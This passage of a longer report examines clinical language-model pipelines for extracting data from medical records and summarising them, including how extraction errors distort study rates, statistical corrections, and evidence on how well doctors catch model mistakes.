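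Besides privacy, an advantage of running an open-weight model locally is that the hospital can keep an old version for as long as its hardware works. If the hospital uses an outside service, the supplier decides when to retire a model, and the hospital has to finish its testing by then.

In Brussels, the team first tests a new model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and on its own standard tasks. Selected doctors then use the model for a fixed period, and the team releases or rejects it based on their feedback. The internal tasks are probably the most useful part, because exam scores can mislead. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* found that MedGemma 27B scored 87.7% on established questions but fell short of the 65% pass mark on new clinical content. The doctors' feedback has the same weakness as the ratings, since doctors can report only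 the errors they notice. Running the new model on the hospital's labelled notes would show which fields had got better or worse.

### What cheaper models leave unsolved

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article from the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The fall is fastest just after a model first reaches that score and slows over the next two years. They measured this on mathematics, science and games, and they warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real costs, so the cost of clinical extraction may not fall in the same way.

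Open-weight models are also close behind the best commercial ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available commercial model first matched each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

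For most hospitals, a gap of a few months hardly matters, because they take longer than that to approve a new model. Model size is a bigger obstacle. Kimi describes K3.1 Pro as a "3T-class" model, meaning it has about 3 trillion parameters. Even at four bits each, the parameters would need about 1,500 GB of memory, and the eight processors in the $400,000 Brussels server have a combined 1,130 GB or so. A hospital that wants to keep its notes in the building will therefore usually run something smaller than the best open model. Judging by the Finnish evidence, the smaller model may be only slightly less accurate at looking up facts in a record.

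Lower prices do much less to reduce the rest of the work. A 13-fold fall in price would cut Weng and colleagues' $21.80 bill for GPT-5.3 Chat to $1.68, but labelling reports for a test would take as long as before. Someone would still have to fix a faulty connection to the pathology results, check a sample of answers against the notes, and repeat the tests after each change of model. A lower price from an outside company also makes no difference where the law or hospital policy forbids sending notes to it.

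## A urology research database in San Francisco: how extraction errors change findings

A researcher who takes 10,000 values from a database usually can't check them against the patients' records, as a doctor can after asking an assistant about one patient. A small share of wrong values can change a study's conclusion.

The urology department at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) keeps a research database on prostate, bladder and kidney cancer, including details of 7,000 patients with prostate cancer collected over 20 years. Staff fill it by reading records, and they often fall behind. *Development and Validation of a Generative Artificial Intelligence-Based Pipeline* (Carlisle, Pace and colleagues, 2026) describes UODBLLM, a program that uses GPT-4 to do some of this work. It processed 1,800 reports for about $16, but the team did not check whether the values from those reports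 were right.

### From an MRI report to a database field

The program works through prostate MRI reports in batches of 100.

1. It fetches the text of new reports from the research database, which gets them from the hospital's record system.
2. It fetches a prompt, which the team also keeps in the database. The prompt is in XML, a format that marks each part of a text with a named tag. It contains a JSON schema and plain-language instructions for 16 fields, such as prostate volume and cancer stage.
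3. It inserts the whole report into the prompt and sends it to Versa, UCSF's own secure installation of OpenAI's models.
4. It checks the reply against the schema. If a request fails, the program retries up to five times, then logs the failure and puts the report back in the queue.
5. It writes the values into the matching columns of the database.

Researchers can edit a prompt without changing the program, and the system tracks prompt versions. Processing a report took 8.9 seconds on average and cost 0.9 cents.

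Carlisle and colleagues emphasise a completion rate of 100%, meaning that the program processed every report. For accuracy, they rely on two of their own earlier studies. In one, with 424 prostate MRI reports, the median accuracy across fields was 98.1%. In the other, with 228 reports, every field was over 95% accurate. This is good evidence that GPT-4 can read such reports, but at 98.1% accuracy, about 550 of the 28,800 values from the new reports would be wrong.

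The program can leave a field empty, but the paper describes no rule for uncertain values. If a radiologist writes that a tumour has "possibly" grown beyond the prostate, GPT-4 might record the growth as present or absent, or leave the field empty. Nobody looking at the database could tell that the report was uncertain. Researchers can compare values with the original report on a review screen, and the team says people still need to check critical values.

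### How a complication rate of 2% becomes 4.84%

An accuracy figure doesn't show whether a pipeline's errors are mostly missed cases or mostly false positives, and the difference matters a great deal in a study of a rare event. Suppose a pipeline searches the notes of 10,000 patients for a surgical complication that 200 of them (2%) had. With a recall of 95%, it finds 190 of the 200. With a specificity of 97% (the share of patients without the complication that it correctly leaves unflagged), it wrongly flags 3% of the other 9,800 patients, or 294 people.

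The database now records 484 complications, a rate of 4.84%. The pipeline classifies 97% of patients correctly, but most of the complications it records never happened. Adding more patients would only narrow the 95% confidence interval, currently 4.4% to 5.3%, around the wrong rate.

Now suppose that a second group of 10,000 had a different operation, with a true complication rate of 4%.

| | First group | Second group | Ratio |
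|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the complication | 200 | 400 | 2.0 |
| Found by the pipeline | 190 | 380 | |
| False alarms | 294 | 288 | |
| Recorded complications | 484 (4.84%) | 668 (6.68%) | 1.38 |

The second operation doubles the risk but appears to raise it by only 38%, because false alarms add nearly three percentage points to the rate in each group. The difference between the rates changes much less, shrinking from 2 percentage points to 1.84. A paper that reported only the ratio would therefore mislead readers more than one that also gave the difference.

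Larghero, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interstitial lung disease with large language models*, estimated this effect for interstitial lung disease, a dangerous side effect of some cancer drugs. Two lung specialists reviewed the records of 309 cancer patients with a diagnosis code for the disease, and the team compared the specialists' judgements with the outputs of language models and of older algorithms that use insurance claims. The team then calculated what a safety study would find if a drug tripled the odds of the disease. With a language model reading both claims and notes, the odds would appear to rise 2.67-fold. With one of the older algorithms, the apparent rise would be only 1.07-fold, and detecting the effect would take about 27,200 patients instead of 591.

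These figures are projections, not findings about a real drug. They assume that errors are equally common in patients who took the drug and patients who didn't.

### When the errors differ between groups

Extraction errors make a real ratio between two groups look smaller if the error rate is the same in both. If the rates differ, the errors can create a false difference or hide a real one.

Suppose two hospitals both have a true complication rate of 2%, and the pipeline's recall is 95% at both. Its specificity is 97% at the first hospital but 99% at the second, perhaps because the second uses a clearer note template. The pipeline records 484 complications per 10,000 patients at the first hospital and 288 at the second, so the first appears to have 68% more. If the second hospital's true rate were 4%, the pipeline would record 476 there, and the two hospitals would look about equally safe.

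Differences in recall matter much less than differences in specificity when an event is rare. If recall at the first hospital fell from 95% to 80%, the count would drop only from 484 to 454. For a condition that half the patients have, the two would matter equally.

If a hospital installs a new model that raises specificity from 97% to 99% in the year its surgeons adopt a new technique, recorded complications will fall by 40%, and researchers may wrongly credit the technique. Differences in error rates between groups of patients are harder to notice. The rules for veterans' cancer notes described earlier made more errors in notes about Black veterans than in notes about White ones, so researchers comparing the two groups could mistake a difference in extraction for a difference in health.

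*A Framework for Leveraging “Big Data” to Advance Epidemiology and Improve Quality*, which describes a colonoscopy research programme for US veterans, gives a similar warning about pooled data. Records from 50 sites may include plenty of patients, but the results will be biased if a few sites systematically miss the outcome. The paper also suggests reporting a variable with high precision and poor recall as a minimum rate.

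### Correcting a rate with known error rates

If researchers know the pipeline's recall and specificity, they can work backwards from the recorded rate. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the standard formula, which dates from 1978:

true rate = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the first group this gives (0.0484 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0184 / 0.92 = 0.02. For the second it gives 0.0368 / 0.92 = 0.04, which restores the true ratio of 2.0. The formula corrects only the rates and can't identify which of the 484 patients actually had the complication.

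The result is very sensitive to the assumed specificity. For the first group, researchers would calculate a rate of 3.1% if they assumed 98% specificity, but 0.9% if they assumed 96%. At 95%, the calculated rate is negative, so they would at least know that something was wrong.

Staff would have to read many patients' records to measure specificity well enough. If they estimated it from 300 patients without the complication, the corrected rate of 2% would have a margin of about 2.1 percentage points either way, so researchers would learn almost nothing about the true rate. Reducing the margin to 1 point would require about 1,600 such patients.

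The worked example by Edwards and colleagues has the same problem. In an East African study, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the specificity came from only 32 people. The formula's usual confidence interval may also be unreliable, since *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* describes it as performing poorly.

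The formula also assumes that the error rates apply to the patients in the study. A specificity measured at another hospital may be wrong for them, and a comparison of two groups needs separate error rates for each unless there is good reason to think the rates are equal. *Disease misclassification in electronic healthcare database studies* nevertheless uses the method to correct whooping cough rates from five European databases.

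### Correcting with a random sample of charts

Prediction-powered inference can correct for a model's errors without separate estimates of recall and specificity. *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple version for estimating an average. Researchers average the model's answers, then add the average of the true answer minus the model's answer in a labelled sample.

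Suppose staff read a random 1,000 of the first group's 10,000 charts and find that 20 patients had complications, while the pipeline flagged 48 patients in the same sample. The pipeline overstated the complication rate in the sample by 28 per 1,000, or 2.8 percentage points. Subtracting this from the pipeline's rate of 4.84% for the whole group gives a corrected rate of 2.04%.

The method makes three assumptions:

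- The labelled charts are a random sample of the patients in the study.
- Nobody used those charts to train the model. By the same logic, nobody should have used them to refine the prompt.
- The information that the model needs is available for every patient.

Prediction-powered inference doesn't assume that the model is accurate, but a poor model can make the estimate less precise than it would be without the model, as happens in the example. The table shows the 95% margins, calculated with a variance formula from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

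| Method | Estimated rate | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline alone | 4.84% | 0.4, around the wrong rate |
| Rogan-Gladen, with error rates from the 1,000 charts | 2% | 1.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2% | 1.2 |
| The 1,000 charts alone | 2% | 0.9 |
| PPI++ | 2% | 0.7 |

The researchers would get a better estimate by ignoring the pipeline's other 9,000 answers than by using either of the first two corrections. The pipeline produces so many false positives that correcting for them adds more uncertainty than its answers remove. PPI++ solves this by giving the pipeline's answers a weight between 0 and 1, which should be about 0.35 in this example. With a large enough sample, the PPI++ estimate is at least as precise as one from the labelled charts alone.

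### Choosing which charts to read

Design-based supervised learning goes further by letting staff read some kinds of chart more often than others. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, proposed it for social scientists who use language models to label documents. It first learns from the labelled charts what a flag is worth, then gives every patient a corrected value:

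corrected value = predicted value + (true value − predicted value) / chance of being sampled

The second part applies only when staff have read the patient's chart. If staff read a random tenth of the charts, they will find that about 39% of flagged patients really had the complication. Each flagged patient with an unread chart then counts as 0.39 of a complication. A flagged patient counts as 0.39 + 0.61/0.1, or about 6.5, if staff read the chart and confirm the complication, and as about −3.5 if they rule it out. These numbers make no sense for an individual, but their average is right, and researchers can use them to study how complications relate to age or the type of operation.

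Staff could learn far more from reading 1,000 charts if, instead of choosing them all at random, they read all 484 flagged charts and a random 516 of the 9,516 unflagged ones. They would confirm 190 complications among the flagged patients and, more than half the time, find no missed cases among the 516 unflagged ones. If they found none, they could be 95% confident that the pipeline had missed no more than about 55 patients, which puts the true complication rate between 1.9% and 2.5%. This is much more precise than any of the corrected estimates in the table.

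The method requires researchers to know each chart's chance of selection, and that chance must be above zero for every chart, so they cannot read only the flagged ones.

Egami and colleagues also show that analyses need correction even when the labels are highly accurate. In one of their simulations, the labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals from an uncorrected analysis contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their correction method had low bias and reliable intervals across 18 sets of documents. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) found that Egami and colleagues' method often performed better than prediction-powered inference, but its performance varied more between datasets.

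Both methods treat the human labels as correct, although readers of clinical notes often disagree. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) proposes having ordinary reviewers label the whole sample and an expert decide the final labels for a random subset. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using the expert's labels alone, when the reviewers' labels were informative. The expert must also see some of the cases on which the reviewers agreed, because the reviewers may have made the same mistake.

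Health researchers have begun to use these corrections. Song and colleagues cite a study that estimated obesity from body mass index and corrected the result with body scans of some participants. *From Narratives to Numbers* (2024) uses text that is closer to clinical notes. The text comes from verbal autopsies, interviews with relatives about how someone died. The team used language models and other software to predict the cause of death from the text, then applied a version of PPI++ to study which characteristics were associated with which causes. Their dataset already contained the true cause of every death, so they could test the correction in a way most researchers can't.

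### Counting comorbidities in Calgary

The Calgary chart review by Martin and colleagues shows how much the choice of model could change a count. Recall divided by precision is the number of cases a model records for each true case.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Recorded cases per true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.40 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.96 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Phi-4 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 1.05 |

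The last column is approximate because recall and precision are averages over several conditions. Still, a researcher using the smallest model would report more than twice as many cases as the chart review found, much as in the complication example.

For every 100 true cases, Phi-4 misses 19 and wrongly flags about 24 others. These errors nearly cancel out, so its total is only about 5% too high. That total might be accurate enough for planning how many clinics a region needs, but Phi-4 would be a bad way to choose patients for a study. The errors would also no longer cancel out in a group where the condition was much rarer. Martin and colleagues conclude that such models can already be considered in place of some administrative data, though results varied considerably between conditions.

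### Which myeloma fields to trust

In the myeloma study, the best set-up for each of the 12 fields had an F1 between 0.59 and 0.99. O'Brien Del Campo and colleagues looked for ways to predict which fields would be difficult. Two people had labelled each note and a third had settled their disagreements, so the team could measure how closely each person's labels matched the final ones. This agreement predicted the models' performance better than model size or prompt style did. A human agreement score 0.1 higher was associated with a model F1 about 0.1 higher.

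They suggest that a small model is largely adequate when the human score is above 0.8, and that harder fields need either a large model with step-by-step reasoning or manual work. The advice is easy to follow because a team that builds a reference standard will already have the human scores. But the threshold comes from 12 fields and two Llama 3 models, so it may be too strict for newer models.

The team also ran the best set-up on all the notes written about 200 patients within 120 days of diagnosis. The same fact often appeared in several notes, which could help researchers catch a mistake in one of them. Dates were less certain because the program looked for a date near each mention and used the date of the visit if it found none. A relapse from the previous year could therefore look new if a doctor mentioned it without a date.

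### Forms that are mostly empty

A case report form is the standard set of questions that a study answers about each patient. *Toward Automatic Filling of Case Report Forms* (Kaczmarek, Ferrazzi and colleagues, 2026) presents 290 notes from an emergency department in Turin, labelled for a 134-item form designed for studies of breathlessness and fainting. A typical note contains answers to only about five of the items, and the right answer to the rest is "unknown".

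Answering "unknown" every time would therefore be 96.3% accurate, compared with 92.0% for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Kaczmarek and colleagues rightly also report macro F1, on which the model scored 0.548 and always answering "unknown" scored 0.353.

For a typical note, the model correctly filled in about two items and invented values for about eight that the note didn't mention. At least 79% of the values it entered were wrong. These figures suggest the opposite of the paper's description of the model as cautious, with a bias towards "unknown". Every answer was one of the permitted values, so a format check would have passed them all.

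A 2026 competition based on these forms drew 32 attempts to do better. *sebis at CRF Filling 2026* (Sommer, Till and Matthes, 2026) describes an entry that ran MedGemma 27B on local hardware. For each item, the program first asked the model whether the note contained the information, and asked for the value only if the answer was yes. Both prompts included ten worked examples.

| Set-up | Macro F1 on development notes | False entries per correct entry |
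|---|---|---|
| One question, no examples | 0.330 | 12.6 |
| Two questions, no examples | 0.423 | 2.5 |
| One question, ten examples | 0.572 | 1.3 |
| Two questions, ten examples | 0.604 | 1.1 |

(The last column assumes that the paper's three error rates, which add up to 100%, are shares of a single total.) The examples helped most, and the first question removed many invented values, but the final version still made slightly more false entries than correct ones. It scored 0.55 on the official test, while the winner, which used a commercial model, scored 0.68. Sommer and colleagues say their model still tended to treat negated findings as present. A study that used these forms unchecked would record many symptoms that patients didn't have.

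### What quality-control proposals require

Reporting guidelines such as TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for studies that use large language models in health care, concern what a paper should disclose. Other proposals deal with the extracted data itself. Estevez, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*, propose a framework called VALID, which has three parts:

- Compare each variable with the work of expert human readers, and break the results down by demographic group.
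- Run automatic checks for values that are implausible or contradict each other.
- Repeat a known analysis with the extracted data and see whether the result is the same.

The second part catches errors that a score for a single variable can miss. Flatiron Health's *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* explains that a date error of only a few days can put events in the wrong order. If a pipeline dates a complication two days before the operation that caused it, a study may not count it as a complication.

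In *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer Real-World Dataset*, Ward, Qian and colleagues (2026) applied VALID to 373,524 patients. On test sets of 349 to 500 patients, the F1 scores for three variables were 0.5% to 2.1% lower than those of human readers. For one group of drugs, median survival was 25.3 months in the extracted data and 24.4 months in data people had collected. For another group of drugs, it was 15.8 and 15.9 months. The results are encouraging, but the researchers work for Flatiron Health, which sells such data and developed VALID. Agreement on survival also doesn't guarantee that a study of a rare side effect would reach the correct result.

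In *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) ask for more detail about the pipeline. Researchers should report how many replies fit the schema, how many required fields contain a valid value, and how often human labellers agreed. They should break errors down by cause, such as negation or uncertainty, and test the pipeline on data from elsewhere. Each value should come with the passage that supports it and a record of the model, prompt and schema versions. The pipeline should send a person any case that fails a check, has low confidence or looks unlike the notes used in testing.

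UODBLLM meets some of these requirements, since it checks replies against a schema and tracks prompt versions. Its paper defines completeness as the share of reports with a value in a given field, but gives no results by field and reports no test of accuracy on the 1,800 reports.

*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) reports such a test of a dataset built from discharge summaries. After the team had stopped changing the pipeline, three doctors compared 13,744 extracted items with the original text. Accuracy ranged from 92.2% to 99.8% across the sections of the summaries. The team had calculated that it needed at least 171 cases per section. That is enough to measure overall accuracy to within 6 percentage points, but far too few to measure specificity for a rare complication.

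People can also check a model's answers routinely. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* reports that people who verified a model's answers worked faster and produced more accurate data than people who did the whole review by hand. UCSF could do this for its database by using the existing review screen to check every critical value, and by fully checking a random sample of reports to estimate the errors in everything else.

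## Two tools in live care: finding social needs and summarising records

Researchers can correct a rate for extraction errors by reading a sample of charts, but that correction doesn't protect a patient when staff base care on an incorrect output. Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital uses a general model to find patients' social needs, and a seven-hospital US health system uses one to summarise records. The usual safeguard is to have a trained person read the output. In one trial, doctors removed most of the statements a model had invented but missed most of the abbreviations it had misread.

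### From old notes to an offer of help

A social need is a problem such as unstable housing, hunger or lack of transport that affects a patient's health or makes it unsafe to send them home. San Francisco General is a safety-net hospital, meaning it serves people who often can't get care elsewhere. *Deploying an AI-Based Social Needs Extraction Engine* (Raths, 2026) describes how the hospital's tool finds these needs.

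1. The model reviews the structured fields and the notes in a patient's record for needs in 22 areas.
2. The tool matches these needs with services that might help.
3. A social worker reviews the assessment and the matches before any recommendation reaches the patient.
4. The tool can help to complete the referral form. The team has built about 20 forms so far.

The hospital can count the needs it finds and the forms it sends, but the team is still developing the follow-up that would show whether a referral led to help.

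The evidence on accuracy comes from what appears to be an earlier version, which covered 15 kinds of information. Kothari, Vossler and colleagues (2025), in *When the Domain Expert Has No Time*, report that the hospital's 23 inpatient social workers spent over 300 hours a week, or about 13 hours each, reading old notes before they met patients. The tool used GPT-4o to read notes from a patient's two most recent visits or admissions, up to ten of each type. It then showed a separate entry for each kind of information, with supporting quotations.

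The team had no reference standard because social workers summarised notes in their heads and had never written down an example. The social workers could also spare only an hour every few weeks. The data scientists therefore wrote the first definitions using training material for new social workers and old social work notes. Clinicians and clinical researchers with some data science experience then labelled a few notes using the same instructions as the model, which showed them which instructions were unclear. The social workers dealt only with the remaining disagreements.

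The team first prompted the model to find any mention of mental health. The final prompt lists symptoms and types of treatment, and excludes a resident "feeling scared". The team also stopped looking for interpersonal violence, because recognising it took professional judgement that the people checking the tool didn't have. They replaced that category with a broader one for safety concerns.

### What an agreement of 89% can hide

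Four people labelled 85 notes to test the final prompt. The tool agreed with them 89% of the time, the same rate at which they agreed with each other. The rate between annotators is very rough, since only about nine notes had more than one annotator. The tool did worst on the reason for the consultation (65%) and the patient's contacts (72%).

Agreement, like accuracy, can also be high because a need is rare. If only five of the 85 notes mentioned hunger, the minimum the team aimed for, a tool that never reported hunger would reach 94% agreement. The actual agreement on food was 95%. Kothari and colleagues planned their sample size around recall but reported agreement in their main results.

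They chose the notes well, using a form of enriched sampling. Notes that a model rated as likely to mention a social need had a better chance of being selected, but every note had a minimum chance, such as 5%.

While refining the prompts, the team used a second model to judge the tool's answers. The judge's average agreement with the tool rose from 77% to 95%. On patient contacts, its agreement reached 99%, while people agreed with the tool only 72% of the time. The judge therefore helped find vague instructions but couldn't replace human checking.

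The social workers thought the tool would very likely speed up their work. The study can't confirm this, because the team had not yet tried the tool in everyday use.

### Why hospitals look for social needs in notes

Staff rarely record social needs as diagnosis codes. In *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, Guevara, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2024) found that their models identified 93.8% of patients with these needs, while diagnosis codes captured 2.0%. According to Medical Xpress (2024), the team labelled 800 notes from 770 cancer patients for six topics, including housing, employment and transport.

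Fine-tuned models did best in the study, except that they did not beat GPT-4 with ten examples on problems that could harm health. The ChatGPT models were also more likely than the fine-tuned models to change their answer when the team added a patient's race or gender to the text. If this happened in a hospital, two patients with the same housing problem could get different offers of help.

The 93.8% figure is recall, so it doesn't show how many patients the models wrongly flagged. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) examines shortcut learning, one possible cause of such errors. A model takes a shortcut when it relies on words that often accompany an answer instead of on evidence for it. For example, it might record drug use because the note mentions heavy drinking, even if the patient has never taken drugs.

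### A summary tool that used 5.8% of the notes

Inpatient Insights, a tool in Epic's record system, summarises the state of a patient in hospital. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated it across the seven hospitals in a preprint posted at the end of August 2026. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main results. The study covered 706 summaries from 445 hospital encounters.

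The researchers built an automatic detector that split each summary into single statements and looked for unsupported ones. They used the summaries in three groups:

| Purpose | Summaries | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the detector | 30 | 2,012 |
| Comparing it with physicians' judgements | 5 | 295 |
| Measuring the error rate | 671 | 40,452 |

The detector flagged 11.79% of the statements in the last group, not of the summaries. An average summary had about 60 statements, so about seven of them would have been flagged.

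The detector makes mistakes too. It agreed with the physicians on 96.95% of the statements in the comparison and disagreed on nine. If it disagreed equally often on the rest, the true error rate could be from just under 9% (if every disagreement was a false alarm) to nearly 15% (if every one was a missed error). The comparison also covered only five summaries, a small sample for judging a detector. Yesil Science calls the flagged statements "fabricated" but doesn't break them down by seriousness, though a wrong date matters much less than an invented diagnosis.

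The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, which is a little unfair. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes the tool as analysing recent data, so it leaves out many older notes by design. Hospital notes also repeat each other a great deal. But an old note may be the only record of a bad reaction to an anaesthetic.

The San Diego summary tool had a similar limitation. According to *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, it drew only on discharge summaries and notes by emergency and outpatient physicians, so anything that only a nurse had written down would have been missing from the model's input.

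The summaries in the seven hospitals were also inconsistent. The researchers compared 385 pairs of earlier and regenerated summaries, and only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. Some differences may be legitimate if new notes arrived between the two summaries. If no new notes arrived, two doctors who open the same record could read different accounts of the patient.

Almost all clinicians (97.8%) found the tool easy to use, but only 46.1% used it frequently and 45.3% expected it to make them more efficient. Nearly half (45.9%) were comfortable relying on it with little verification. That seems worryingly high for a tool with about seven flagged statements per summary, though Yesil Science takes the figure as a sign of scepticism.

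Many hospitals have similar tools. According to Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026), Epic's chart summaries are used over 16 million times a month, nearly three times as often as in November 2025. Idem Labs is a consultancy that argues for outside evaluation of such tools, so it has a stake in the subject.

### Why an omission is harder to notice than an invention

Suppose a tool summarises a patient's record of 200 notes in 60 statements, using only 12 of the notes. To find invented statements, a doctor has to look up at most 60 things, skipping any they already know to be true. But to find omissions, they have to read the other 188 notes, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

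People can also question an invented detail when they see it. If the summary wrongly lists a penicillin allergy, the patient may say that they have taken penicillin without trouble. If it leaves out a real allergy, nothing on the screen prompts anyone to ask. The doctor can't tell whether the patient has no allergies, has one that nobody recorded, or has one recorded in a note the tool never opened.

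Fixed headings make some omissions easier to see. A social worker using the San Francisco tool can see an empty housing entry and ask about it, whereas a reader could easily miss that a paragraph of prose didn't mention housing. A list of the documents consulted, like the one in the Brussels assistant, also helps because readers can see which documents the model wasn't given.

Omissions are also harder to count, because a summary has to leave out most of the record and reviewers must first agree on what was important enough to include. Two studies may report different omission rates only because their reviewers had different standards.

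### From GPT-4 to newer models

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith et al., 2025) tested two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, on 100 randomly chosen adult emergency department visits at UCSF. Only 33% of GPT-4's summaries and 10% of GPT-3.5's were free of errors. GPT-4's summaries tended to include invented details in the care plan and to omit details from the physical examination and the history of the complaint. A doctor checking such a summary should therefore look for different errors in different sections.

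Stanford tried a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in live care. From August 2025, 11 doctors on a 24-bed unit received a secure email every morning with draft discharge summaries for their patients (Stanford University, 2026). Over ten weeks and 384 discharges, they used text from the drafts 57% of the time and gave detailed safety feedback on 100 drafts. The table compares their feedback, as reported by the medical reference service epocrates, with the results for GPT-4.

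| Share of summaries with | GPT-4 at UCSF | Gemini 2.5 Pro at Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 47% | 25% |
| Unsupported content | 42% | 2% |
| Inaccuracies | 10% | 20% |

Invented content seems to have become much rarer, while omissions are still common. But the improvement is probably smaller than it looks in the table, because the UCSF researchers were looking for errors, whereas the Stanford doctors reported what they noticed during a working day. The two groups may also have distinguished inventions from inaccuracies differently, which could explain why inaccuracies appear to have doubled.

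Most errors in both studies were minor. The UCSF errors had an average score of 0.57 out of 7 for potential harm, and only three scored 4 ("potential for permanent harm") or more. The Stanford doctors rated 88% of the drafts as having no potential for harm. They thought one draft was likely to cause moderate harm, but TechTarget reports that two independent investigators found it posed no risk.

Error rates per sentence look much lower. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the London company Tortus AI, studied model-written consultation notes. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, which quotes their results, clinicians found invented content in 1.47% of the 12,999 sentences they checked, and the omission rate was 3.45%.

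Such small rates add up over a whole note, as they do over the fields of a record. If errors are independent, a note of 30 sentences has a 36% chance of containing at least one invented statement, not far below GPT-4's 42% at UCSF. Clinicians judged that 44% of the invented statements could affect a diagnosis or treatment.

Doctors' own summaries are also imperfect, so a draft with some errors may still be an improvement. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch academic hospital. The doctors' summaries were slightly more complete but less concise than the model's, and correctness did not differ significantly. Both reviewers trusted the doctor's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%.

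### What doctors catch when they review a draft

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a paediatric emergency department that provides the most direct evidence on clinician review. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents written from the standard template or drafted by an open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers. Doctors reviewed each model draft before signing it. The researchers analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with a model draft.

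| Error in the draft | Number | Corrected | Left in the final document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

The numbers are small, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A doctor who has just examined a child will probably notice a symptom the child never had. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to spot, because it reads like ordinary medical language and the draft no longer shows the original letters.

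In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of primary care in Nairobi, a model read "FGC", which stood for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". Of the study's 1,469 responses, 50 had invented or inaccurate content, and 14 of those involved misread abbreviations or drug names. Most doctors would notice the FGC mistake, but they could easily miss one that fits the patient's condition, such as the wrong meaning of "PCI" in a heart patient who also has cancer.

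The doctors in the paediatric trial edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but 20 of the 44 errors in the table remained, so counting edits would have made their review look more reliable than it was. Yesil gives no figure for omissions, which are probably the errors reviewers are least likely to catch.

None of the discrepancies in the final documents was rated as seriously consequential. But the model drafted only 58 documents, so serious errors could still occur in as many as one in 20. Families understood the discharge information about equally well in both groups.

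Two other studies also cast doubt on review as a safeguard. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that NYU Langone tried Epic's drafting tool on 100 general medicine admissions. Residents, who are doctors in training, changed a smaller share of the model's drafts than of summaries written by physicians, even though the senior doctors who read the notes afterwards found more inaccuracies in those that began as a model's draft. The title refers to automation bias, the tendency to trust a polished output from a machine and overlook its mistakes.

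The NYU result also shows that a second reader can find errors the first one left in. But a second reading takes senior doctors' time, and hospitals adopt these tools largely to save time.

In South Korea, six emergency doctors wrote discharge notes for 50 cases with and without a model's help. According to JUCM, an urgent care journal, the model's drafts scored 4.34 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.23 after the doctors edited them and 4.03 for notes the doctors wrote alone. The doctors may have cut details they thought unnecessary, but their editing can't have restored much that the model had left out. With the model's help, the median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds, which leaves little time to compare a draft with the record.

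### Designs that make checking easier

The Stanford drafts linked every statement to its source note, so a doctor could check it without searching the record. The doctors reported no citation errors and invented content in only 2% of the drafts. These results are encouraging, but the pilot had no comparison group of doctors who received the same drafts without links. The low rate of invented content may be due to the newer model, and doctors may not have opened many of the links.

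Links should help most with unsupported statements, which the doctors in the paediatric trial already caught fairly well. They can help with abbreviations only if the doctor has a reason to click. The summary could keep the original letters next to the expansion, as in "fair general condition (FGC)", so that the doctor can see that the model had to interpret them. A hospital could also give the model a list of its own abbreviations, as Schipper and colleagues did for nausea and vomiting.

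The San Francisco prototype marked each kind of information with a green tick if people had validated it in testing, and an orange one if the social worker should check it against the quotations. This directs attention to the weaker fields. A green tick means that the tool usually got that field right on the test notes, but a social worker might think it means someone has checked this patient's entry. The tool was right about housing 85% of the time in the test, and at that rate it would still be wrong about many people.

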